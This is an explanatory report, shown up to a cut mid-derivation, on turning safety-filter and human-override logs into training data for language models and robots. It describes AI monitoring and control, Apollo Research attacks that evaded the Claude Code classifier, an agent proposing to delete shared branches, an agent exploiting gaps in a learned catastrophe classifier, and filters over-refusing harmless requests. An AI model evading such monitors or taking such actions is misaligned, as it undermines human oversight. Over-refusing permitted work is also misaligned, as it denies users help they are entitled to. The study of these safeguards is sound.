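# Retraining AI Models on the Records of Their Safety Filters

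## What is a logged intervention, and what can be retrained on it?

A safety filter is a separate mechanism that checks what an AI model is about to say or do and can stop or change it. Companies run these filters behind chat assistants and programming agents, and engineers build them into robots. Similar, older systems screen social-media posts and card payments. In this report, the base model is the model whose proposals the filter checks, though elsewhere the phrase often means a model that has had only its first, general round of training. An intervention occurs when the filter, or a person overseeing the system, blocks, replaces or pauses a proposal. An intervention log is the stored record of these events. Developers can turn the log into training data, so that the next version of the model or the filter learns from these interventions.

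For language models, the filter is usually a classifier, a model (often a smaller one) that scores how likely each text is to be harmful. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) describe a filter that rejects an output y when t(y) ≥ τ, where t(y) is the output's score and τ is a threshold. One advantage, they note, is that developers can update the filter when policies change while the generating model stays broadly capable. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, distinguish input filters, which check what goes into the model, from output filters, which check what comes out.

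In robotics, a filter that blocks an action must supply another, because a moving machine cannot simply do nothing. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the filter into a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy that provides safe actions, and a rule for switching between the learned policy and the fallback. Usually the switch is all or nothing, so the robot carries out the learned action while the margin stays above a set minimum and the fallback action otherwise.

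### The kinds of intervention

Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, can block, redirect or pause a request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request. If a user asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security hole), the system may redirect the request by rerunning it on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and labeling the answer with that model's name. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the system pauses instead, and the user must edit the message or send it to the weaker model manually. Redirects can also have purposes other than withholding capability. OpenAI (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that sends the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to a different model to provide a more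 helpful reply.

Interventions matter more for a software agent, because it acts instead of only answering. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands and changes files on a user's machine. In its original default mode, it pauses for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most of these pauses by judging each risky command before it runs. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. A single task can therefore produce several related log entries.

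Human correction is the remaining kind. A person refuses the command, or substitutes a better one, without any prompting from a filter's score.

### What a log entry holds

The entry below is invented apart from its first two rows, which follow a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | The user wrote "clean up old branches"; the agent then listed the branches on the shared server |
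| Proposed output | A command deleting every remote branch that matches a pattern |
| Score | 0.83 |
| Threshold | 0.50 |
| Filter version | 14 |
| Executed output | No deletion; the agent asked the user which branches to remove |
| Later review | The user meant only the branches on her own machine, so the block was right |

Nobody can check the verdict without the context, because the same deletion would be fine if the user had asked for it by name. The context includes more than the last message. Claude's chat classifiers also read memory, files and web results, and Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback. A filter may also receive less context than the model had. The classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that a persuasive explanation cannot lead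 to a bad decision. A reviewer who reads the whole transcript is therefore judging from different information than the filter had, so a careful log would mark which parts the filter received.

A log entry may lack the model's proposed output. If an input filter fires before the model has written anything, there is no proposal, and the entry records a suspicious question rather than a failure of the model. In robotics, the proposal is lost if the log records only the fallback action that replaced it. Many different unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action, as Cao and colleagues point out, so such a log cannot distinguish a near miss from a large error.

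The score and the threshold should be logged together. Against a threshold of 0.50, a score of 0.51 is weak evidence of harm and 0.99 is much stronger, but a log that records only "blocked" loses this difference. Without the threshold, nobody can tell whether blocks rose because the model got worse or because an operator made the filter stricter. Commercial filters vary in what they return. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, the manual page for a filter service from Amazon's cloud division, lists the action, its reason, the filter's version and the output text. It lists a numerical score and a threshold for one type of check, but only a confidence grade for harmful content. None of the fields records whether the verdict was correct.

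The meaning of a logged block depends on which version of the filter produced it. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a filter that stopped almost all biology questions, then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in testing. The new version would allow most of what the old version stopped. A dataset that pools records from both versions without a version field gives opposite labels to the same kind of question.

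A developer can use the executed output to tell which model wrote the text the user received. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that statistics filed under the requested model are wrong whenever a fallback model answered. After one fallback, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model with no marker in the text. The response still names the model that answered, and its usage record, which the guide recommends as the most reliable check, shows that a fallback model served the turn. A developer who trained on these transcripts without checking those fields would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. They could also confuse a classifier's block with the model's own refusal, because both return the same stop reason and the field that distinguishes them can be empty. Inspect, the testing tool of the UK government's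 AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model served each generation.

Later review is the only field that can contradict the filter. Its quality depends on the reviewer, and quick human approval is a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact gap should be treated with some caution, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, users approve 97% of such prompts in ordinary use, so their approval is weak evidence that a command was safe. A slower review can add information missing from the original verdict. For sessions flagged in May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade how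 severe the harm was and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for it.

### One million responses

Suppose a hypothetical system produces one million responses, 1% of them harmful. Its filter stops 90% of the harmful responses and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

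The filter stopped 9,900 harmless responses (false positives) and let through 1,000 harmful ones (false negatives). Precision is the share of interventions that were correct, in this case 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. Although the filter stops only 1% of harmless responses, more than half the entries in its log are mistakes, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

Published error rates are rarely enough to determine the precision of a real log, meaning the share of blocked actions that were actually dangerous. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions blocked) of 0.4% for the Claude Code classifier on 10,000 real commands from its own staff. The false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions let through) was 17%, but this was measured on a separate set of only 52 actions, so it is based on about nine misses. Precision also depends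 on how common dangerous commands are in ordinary traffic, which can't be determined from either set. At those error rates, precision would be about 68% if one command in a hundred were dangerous, and about 17% if one in a thousand were.

A stricter filter misses fewer dangerous commands but blocks more harmless ones. The Claude Code classifier has a fast first stage that errs toward blocking. Used alone, it would block 8.5% of harmless commands and miss 6.6% of the dangerous ones in the set of 52. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has flagged. It removes most of the false positives but also lets more dangerous commands through, so the full system blocks 0.4% of harmless commands and misses 17% of the dangerous ones.

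### What the log can change

Developers can train on such records in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on chosen examples, making similar outputs more likely. It requires examples worth copying, such as the executed output or a reviewer's correction. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This requires only the scores, so developers can start with a penalty for each intervention.

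When developers retrain the filter itself, the responses it stopped are logged as examples of harm, the new filter learns from them, and its decisions fill the next log. If nobody corrects the labels, the 9,900 false positives enter training as examples of harm, and under some conditions such errors grow from round to round. Developers can break this loop by adding labels that don't come from the filter. For Fable 5, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, and built new training data from the revised rules. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic attacks that had got past the Claude Code classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about what it was protecting. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the revised classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old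 one had caught.

Retraining the base model creates a longer loop. The filter intervenes on some of the model's responses, and training then steers the model away from whatever drew the interventions. Ball and Haupt call it a standard approach to train the generating model so that the filter stops it less often. The filter stays the same, but it receives different responses, so the log changes too. If training halves the harmful responses in the example to 5,000 and the filter's error rates stay the same, the filter makes 4,500 correct interventions and 9,950 wrong ones. Its precision falls from 48% to 31%, which makes the log worse training data even though the model has improved.

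Tests are the least obvious of the three targets. Developers turn past failures into test cases, the next version has to pass them before release, and its new failures become more test cases. The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test set came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. François and colleagues describe a more automated method, in which developers run a classifier over user logs to find adversarial prompts for both evaluation and fine-tuning. This saves labour, but it can put the same mistake into both the training data and the test. A model that has learned to refuse a harmless kind of question would then score well for refusing it.

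All three targets appear in one case from July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures during limited internal use that its tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the session. It found that better results on the new tests were associated with safer behaviour in use. This is the company's own account, and because it made several changes together, it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

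The case shows why developers want these records. They document real events that expose the current model's weaknesses, including ones no test writer had thought of. They are also hard to get any other way. Anthropic says its set of 52 is small because, for each example, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone then has to capture and label the attempt.

A block records that a score crossed a threshold, which may have been set for reasons other than the harm in any particular response. Fable 5's biology filter has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks questions that Anthropic considers very likely benign. That may be sound policy for a dangerous subject, but using those blocks as training labels marks responses as harmful when they were blocked as a precaution. A blocked response also usually leaves no outcome against which to check the verdict. In the example,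 copying the filter's verdicts onto all one million responses would give labels that are 98.9% correct, but more than half of the "harmful" labels, from which a model learns what to avoid, would be wrong.

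## What should a model learn when its action was overridden?

When a robot's filter blocks an action, it has to supply another, so the log contains two actions but only one result. Suppose a reinforcement learning model driving a small car proposes an acceleration of 3. The filter cuts this to 1 because a wall is close, and the car earns a reward of 1. Before engineers can train on this record, they have to decide which action to credit with the reward.

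Crediting the reward to the proposed action teaches the model that proposing an acceleration of 3 earns a reward of 1. If the model proposes 1 on another lap, the filter allows it and the car earns 1 again. The two proposals now look equally good, so nothing moves the model away from the one the filter had to correct. Crediting the executed action correctly teaches the model that an acceleration of 1 earns 1, but it leaves no record for 3, so the model can only guess the value of 3 from other actions. The simplest fix is to credit the proposal and subtract a penalty, such as 0.5, whenever the filter intervenes.

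| What the training data credit | Learned value of proposing 3 | Learned value of proposing 1 | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 1 | 1 | Indifferent between them |
| The executed action | No data | 1 | Learns nothing about 3 |
| The proposal, minus 0.5 for an override | 0.5 | 1 | Prefers 1 |

The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose a model that usually proposes about 3 also tries 2.9 and 3.1, and the filter replaces each proposal with 1. A flat penalty of 0.5 is the same for all three, so it gives no information about which direction is better. If the penalty is instead 0.125 times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, it is still 0.5 for a proposal of 3, but about 0.45 for 2.9 and 0.55 for 3.1. Training can then use this difference to move the model's proposals toward the actions that the filter accepts.

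A penalty also trains the model on the filter's mistakes. When the filter blocks a harmless action, the model already loses the reward that action would have earned, and a penalty teaches it to avoid proposing the action at all. In the hypothetical log of 18,900 interventions, more than half of the penalties would fall on harmless outputs.

### Why researchers store different actions

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) states that on-policy methods must store the proposed action. An on-policy method learns only from choices that the current version of the model has just made, and it makes the choices that turned out well more probable. In the example, the model chose 3. It may have given 1 almost no probability, so an update that treats 1 as the model's choice would be based on a false assumption. The stored record therefore pairs the proposed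 action, 3, with the reward and next state that the executed action, 1, produced. In effect, the filter becomes part of the environment, much as a speed limiter is part of a car and keeps the pedal from having any further effect past a certain point.

Off-policy methods can learn from actions that something other than the current model chose, usually by sampling old records from a store called a replay buffer. They can use the same pairing, or treat the filter as an expert and store its action instead. Many of them train a critic, a second network that estimates how much future reward will follow from an action. *SAFTER* (2026), a method for robots whose conditions change after training, trains the critic on the executed action. Training it on the proposal would mix the car's behavior with the filter's, because the car never accelerated at 3. Cao and colleagues add that when many unsafe proposals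 lead to the same executed action, the critic gets identical results for all of them and becomes worse at telling actions apart. Records that pair the result with the proposal also go out of date when engineers change the filter, since a new version might turn the same 3 into a 2.

A critic trained only on executed actions still has to improve the actor, the network that proposes actions. To do this, *SAFTER* passes each proposal through the filter before the critic scores it, then calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the score. Its filter moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest point on the boundary of the safe region. Pushing the proposal further past the boundary doesn't change that point, so the actor gets no learning signal in that direction. If the car also steers, the actor can use the remaining signal to learn to steer better along the wall, but not to stop proposing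 3.

Other designs therefore add a separate training signal for the proposed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both actions, trains the critic on the executed one, and penalizes the actor for proposals that break the filter's safety condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also stores both and adds an "anticipation loss", which pulls each proposal toward the action that the filter would return. Keeping both actions in the log reduces the dispute over which one to store, because engineers can use the executed action as evidence about the world and the proposal as evidence about the model.

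AutoSafe, a system by Cao and colleagues, changes the override itself by executing a blend of the two actions, (1 − λ) × proposal + λ × safe action, where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. If the safe action is 0 and λ is two thirds, a proposal of 3 becomes 1 and a proposal of 3.3 becomes 1.1. The result still depends on the proposal, so the model keeps receiving a signal during the intervention. Blending also shrinks the random variation that the model uses to explore, here to a ninth of its usual variance. At λ = 1, the safe action replaces the proposal entirely and the signal disappears again.

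### Three changes to training, tested on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three ways of bringing the filter into training, separately and together:

- They filtered every action during training instead of adding the filter afterwards.
- They subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight α times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.
- They started each training episode only from states in which the filter could find a safe way forward.

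The restriction on starting states matters because a drone can be inside its limits and already moving too fast to stay there.

The main test was a simulated quadrotor drone flying a figure-eight in five seconds, with a maximum return (total reward) of 250. The position limits were slightly tighter than the path itself, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. The team trained each version five times and evaluated it from 100 starting points. With all three changes and α = 1, the drone averaged 214.1 with the filter on. A drone trained in the ordinary way and given the filter only for evaluation averaged 200.2. A simpler method, ordinary training with a small penalty for breaking the limits, achieved much of that gain, reaching 210.3. Results within each group varied by about 14 points.

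The difference during training was far larger. With all three changes, the drone broke its limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training without penalties. Versions that combined filtered actions with safe starts needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. But running the filter made each step about five times slower, so reaching that return in simulation would take roughly twice the computing time. The filter looks much more worthwhile on a physical robot, where each step is expensive and a crash even more so.

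The team also flew a real drone, using controllers trained in simulation. Over five flights each, the version with all three changes and α = 1 averaged 316.1 out of 375, against 263.5 for ordinary training and 311.7 for ordinary training with a penalty for breaking the limits. Again, most of the improvement came from having some penalty for danger. The filter also let the model learn without repeatedly breaking the limits first.

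### A theorem about perfect filters

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a filter does not reduce performance in the long run. Many researchers had assumed that it must, because it stops the model from exploring.

The definition of a perfect filter starts from the largest set of states from which some way of acting can avoid failure forever. A car heading for a wall one metre away is outside this set at motorway speed, even though it has not hit anything yet, but inside it at walking pace. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside the set. A perfect filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a and always returns a safe action φ(s, a), which is a itself whenever a is already safe. The model then trains in a filtered world, where proposing a has the consequences and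 the reward of φ(s, a).

The theorem has three parts. The system never fails during training, whatever the model proposes. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered world. And if the model's expected return in the filtered world is within ε of the best possible there, then the model and filter together satisfy

V(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε

for every state s in the safe set. Here V(s) is the expected return of the pair starting from s, and V*(s) is the best return that any policy (any rule for choosing actions) can achieve without ever failing.

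The highest possible return in the filtered world is the same as the highest return a safe policy can get in the real one. A perfect filter never alters the actions of a policy that is already safe, so the best safe policy gets the same return in both worlds. And whatever a model proposes in the filtered world, the filter lets only safe actions through, so the model and filter together amount to a safe policy in the real world.

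The result rests on these assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- Every training episode starts inside the safe set.
- The physics and the rewards stay fixed, and the rewards have an upper and lower limit.
- The same filter runs after deployment.

The first assumption is the most demanding. If the filter misses some dangers, safety during training is no longer guaranteed. If it is too strict, the system stays safe but the claim about performance no longer holds. For example, if an acceleration of 2 was safe and would have earned a reward of 1.5, a model whose filter limits acceleration to 1 can't earn that reward, however long it trains. Filters for language models make both kinds of error. Anthropic's own tests of its Claude Code classifier found false positives and false negatives. These filters also change after deployment, as the biology filter for Fable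 5 did when it was rewritten.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with learned, imperfect filters in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot either drove to a goal among pillars or circled quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated the robot's next movements and allowed an action only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of danger and let some violations through, though fewer than either comparison method. Models trained behind either filter matched or beat the final performance of the unfiltered ones. The first filter was reliable because being stopped is a known safe state for this robot. Many systems have no equivalent, including aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

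### Dependence on the filter

A common objection to training a model behind a filter is that the model comes to rely on the filter. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the model and filter together. In the car example, a model that proposes 3 at every moment could be optimal behind a perfect filter but would hit the wall without one.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect by switching off the filter after training. The table gives the average return on the simulated figure-eight.

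| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalties | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| With the filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With the filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With the filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With the filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The version that performed best with the filter lost about 85% of its return without it. With a penalty ten times larger, the model lost no return on average when the filter was removed and scored only about three points lower with the filter on, although its results varied much more without the filter. This is strong evidence that the size of the penalty controls how much the model depends on the filter, at least on this task. Every version still broke the safety limits without the filter, but those trained with higher penalties did so less often.

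*CBF-RL* (Ames and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a model can learn a safety condition well enough to run without a filter. The method filters the model's actions during training and adds a reward for staying within the condition. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter. This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce dependence on the filter. But successful demonstrations don't guarantee safety, and the drone results are a reason to keep the filter even when the model no longer seems to need it.

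*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite mismatch, in which a model is trained without the filter and deployed with it. Two simulated four-legged robots raced to reach each other's touchdown line, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The robot trained with its deployment filter won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. The team then added the same filter at deployment to four models trained by other safety methods. This raised their rate of violation-free games by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points, and the best of them won only 53.5% of its games.

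In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter only after training cut one model's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. That model had learned safety through training episodes that ended at each violation. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model repeatedly proposing moves that the filter stops, so the robot loses time and position. A model trained with the filter encounters those stops during training and learns tactics that avoid them. Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem to two-player games, provided that both filters are perfect and both players commit to safe actions.

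*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) isolates the same effect within a single method. Its model normally trains through a learned filter on the task reward alone, with no override penalty. Removing the filter from the model's training, while leaving the rest in place, lowered the average return on a circling task from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes from 100% to 98.4%. The size of the drop in return is uncertain because there were only three training runs per version and the lower return varied widely, but its direction agrees with the touchdown game results.

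Training with the deployment filter therefore seems well supported. It is less clear whether to add an override penalty. The theorem doesn't require one, and both 2026 systems do well without one, but on the drone a moderate penalty improved the return even with the filter on. The theorem assumes unlimited training behind a perfect filter, and a penalty may help a model reach the same result with less training. It also offers protection if the filter fails or someone removes it. The case for a penalty is weakest when the filter is often wrong.

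### Learning from human takeovers

When a person takes the filter's place, the log records the model's proposed action and the person's correction. The standard starting point is imitation learning, in which a model copies recorded human actions, but small errors compound. For example, if the human demonstrations only show a car in the middle of the lane, a model that drifts toward the edge has no example to copy there, so it makes a worse choice and drifts further.

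Suppose a model makes a first mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers from it. On average, it spends about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course because a longer task gives the model more chances to err and leaves more steps after each error. This is why, in the worst case, that number grows with the square of the task length.

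*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to prevent this. The model runs and visits the states its own mistakes lead to. An expert labels those states with the action they would have taken, and the developers add the labels to all the earlier data and retrain. After several rounds, the data include examples of getting back from the edge of the lane. If the model can now recover within five steps, the expected error in the example is at most about 0.5 steps in a run of 100 and 1 step in a run of 200, so it grows in proportion to the run's length. The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable, so labels for later states don't help if one error sends the car off a cliff.

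Unlike a safety filter, DAgger executes the model's action even when the expert disagrees, and uses the expert's action only as training data. That is dangerous on a real road, and people find it hard to say how they would steer a car that is not responding to them. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) let the human take control whenever the situation looks unsafe and keep it until the car is back in a safe position. They add only the human's actions during these takeovers to the training data. They tested the method on driving, in simulation and with a real car.

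This design discards part of the record, so it teaches the model how to leave a bad position but not that its own earlier actions led there. It also assumes that the human's correction is worth copying. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and uses the takeover as the signal. The model receives a reward of −1 when a person intervenes and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to the actions that came before. The correction can be clumsy as long as the decision to intervene was sensible. This is the override penalty without the task reward, and it has the same weakness. A nervous supervisor who intervenes too often teaches the model to avoid actions that were fine.

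In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to automate human supervision of a reinforcement learning agent. A person watched the agent play Atari games for about four hours and blocked actions that would cause a defined catastrophe. Each block substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty. The team then trained a classifier on the person's decisions, and the classifier took over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple to recognize, the system prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. It reduced more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations in which the classifier failed. The team estimated that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour.

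Later robot systems combine corrections with reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tasks such as assembly while a person stepped in to correct them. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours on the real robot. Compared with imitation learning, the robots succeeded about twice as often on average and worked 1.8 times faster.

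The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar mixture to a large general-purpose robot model in *π\*0.6* (2025). Its training data combine demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human operators' corrections during those attempts. A learned value function estimates whether each of the robot's actions made success more or less likely, and the model trains on the actions together with these estimates. The company labels the corrections as good without checking them, because it assumes its operators know what they are doing. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. By the company's own measurements, on some of the hardest tasks the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results cover the whole method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

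### Forgetting dangers that the model now avoids

As a model improves and its filter catches the remaining errors, unsafe states become rare in the new data, which creates a problem for later training. Suppose a replay buffer holds the latest 100,000 records. If 5% of them are unsafe, the networks learn from 5,000 unsafe records. If the rate falls to 0.1%, only about 100 will be left once new records have replaced the old ones. Because the networks keep adjusting to the data they receive, their estimates for unsafe states can drift, and the model may start to approach dangers it had learned to avoid.

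Saunders and colleagues saw something similar in a comparison agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. It learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing a few. They attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills while training on new data. Without occasional failures, the agent would lose what it had learned about avoiding catastrophes. Such failures are tolerable in a video game but would be unacceptable in a car.

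The usual remedy is to keep the old records. Zhang and colleagues store unsafe and near-boundary records in a large buffer as the model changes, and use them to train the filter and the critic that estimates danger. The proposing model cannot use them in the same way because its on-policy training method needs fresh data. So it is mostly the filter that retains what their system has learned about danger, which is another reason not to remove it. DAgger protects its model more directly, since every round of retraining includes the labels from all earlier rounds.

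Keeping old records helps only if they include the kinds of actions the model will later have to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic whose buffer contains only the actions of a cautious safety policy. In one example, a robot that has to move a bag without spilling it may never grasp the bag while following that policy. The critic becomes good at estimating how safe the cautious policy is, but at deployment it has to evaluate the ordinary working actions that the robot proposes, such as dragging the bag along a table, which are rare in its training data.

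Zhang and colleagues faced the reverse gap. Their critic relies on estimates of what would happen if a backup policy took over, so they let the backup policy act in some training runs and stored the results only for the critic and filter. When they replaced these runs with ordinary filtered ones, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to about 84% on a simple braking task, where results varied widely between training runs, and to 97.7% on the circling task. They also give a reason for keeping old unsafe records, but they did not measure the effect of doing so separately.

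## How do blocked answers become training data for a language model?

When a safety filter overrides a robot's action, the robot still receives a reward. But a language model's blocked answer usually has no measurable result, so developers train the model on the text in the log. What the model learns depends heavily on what the filter put in the blocked answer's place.

In an invented log entry, a user asks for the exact battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The request is based on one in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). The user could be preparing a firework display or building a bomb. The model drafts an answer with all the figures, the filter scores it at 0.71, above the threshold of 0.50, and the user instead receives "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Developers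 can train the model to copy this refusal, train it to prefer the refusal to the blocked answer, or use the failure to write new tasks and tests.

### Copying the replacement

The simplest method is imitation, in which developers pair the request with the replacement and fine-tune the model on it, usually alongside many ordinary examples. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the replacement, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole replacement. If p is 0.02, the loss is about 3.9, and raising p to 0.9 cuts it to about 0.1. This calculation does not use the blocked answer, which becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

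In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried this on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They wanted to "bake in" the filter's behavior, partly because anyone who downloads an open-source model can leave a separate filter off. They ran a safety classifier over the human conversations in the training data. Whenever it flagged the last message or the reply the model was meant to learn, they replaced the reply with a harmless one and trained as usual. This is the same way an intervention log is turned into training data, although the flagged text was not strictly such a log because people had written it.

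The team tested the trained model on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Human judges rated 75.6% of its replies as safe, compared with 55% for the original model. The original model reached 87.2% when the same classifier filtered its replies. Training therefore improved safety about two thirds as much as the filter did, so it is a useful addition to this filter but a poor substitute for it.

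The choice of replacement affected how much people liked the chatbot. One version learned a stock apology for not knowing what to say, and another learned to switch to a randomly chosen safe topic. When people compared each version with the original, 40% preferred the one that apologized and 46% preferred the one that changed the subject. Only the 40% result differed significantly from an even split.

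The proportion of replaced examples also mattered. At a low setting, the stock-reply version used its stock reply in 17% of Reddit conversations, and an automatic classifier flagged 4.5% of its replies as unsafe. At a setting ten times higher, those figures were 83% and 0.4%. A smaller model trained from the start to change the subject did so too often, even in friendly small talk, and its replies overlapped with human ones about half as much. Further fine-tuning with a better balance of ordinary conversation and subject changes restored the overlap.

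A developer might prefer to delete flagged exchanges rather than replace them. In the experiments with smaller models, the classifier still flagged 6.8% of replies after deletion, compared with 0.2% for the best-balanced version trained on replacements. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has never seen offensive messages has no example of how to respond to them, and may copy the user's language.

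### Preferring the replacement to the blocked answer

Imitation ignores half of the log entry. Preference training uses both answers, with the refusal marked "chosen" and the pyrotechnic figures marked "rejected". Developers used to train a separate reward model on such comparisons and then apply reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, minimizes this loss:

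L = −E[ ln σ( β ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. A smaller β permits larger changes.
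- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all pairs.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

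The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even if the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the blocked answer falls by a larger factor. Some of the lost probability may then go to a third answer that nobody has checked.

The method also works best when the reference model could plausibly have written both answers. The model wrote the blocked answer, but a stock refusal may come from a template. When the model that produced a set of pairs isn't available as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers. A developer with template refusals could likewise fine-tune the reference model on those refusals before preference training.

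### What one-sided pairs do

If developers take the filter's verdicts as they stand, every pair in the log prefers the replacement. To see the effect, suppose that a group of prompts is so similar that training moves the model's behavior on all of them together. Let g be the gap between how much training has favored refusing and how much it has favored answering:

g = ln(π(refuse)/π₀(refuse)) − ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

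The loss on each pair is then −ln σ(βg). With β = 0.1, it falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to about 0.11 at a gap of 22 and 0.007 at a gap of 50. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. β is meant to keep the model near the reference, but it can't when every comparison agrees.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Azar and colleagues with the more general point that DPO can move too far from the reference model and settle on a single response. In practice, the updates shrink and developers stop training, so the gap stays finite. But its size then depends on how long they train and how large each step is, not on evidence about whether these prompts should be refused.

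Now suppose that reviewers find a share r of the blocks to be wrong and reverse those pairs. The average loss becomes

L(g) = −(1 − r) ln σ(βg) − r ln σ(−βg)

At the minimum, the push toward refusing equals the push toward answering, so (1 − r)σ(−βg) = rσ(βg). Since σ(βg)/σ(−βg) = e^(βg), the optimal gap is

g = ln((1 − r)/r) / β

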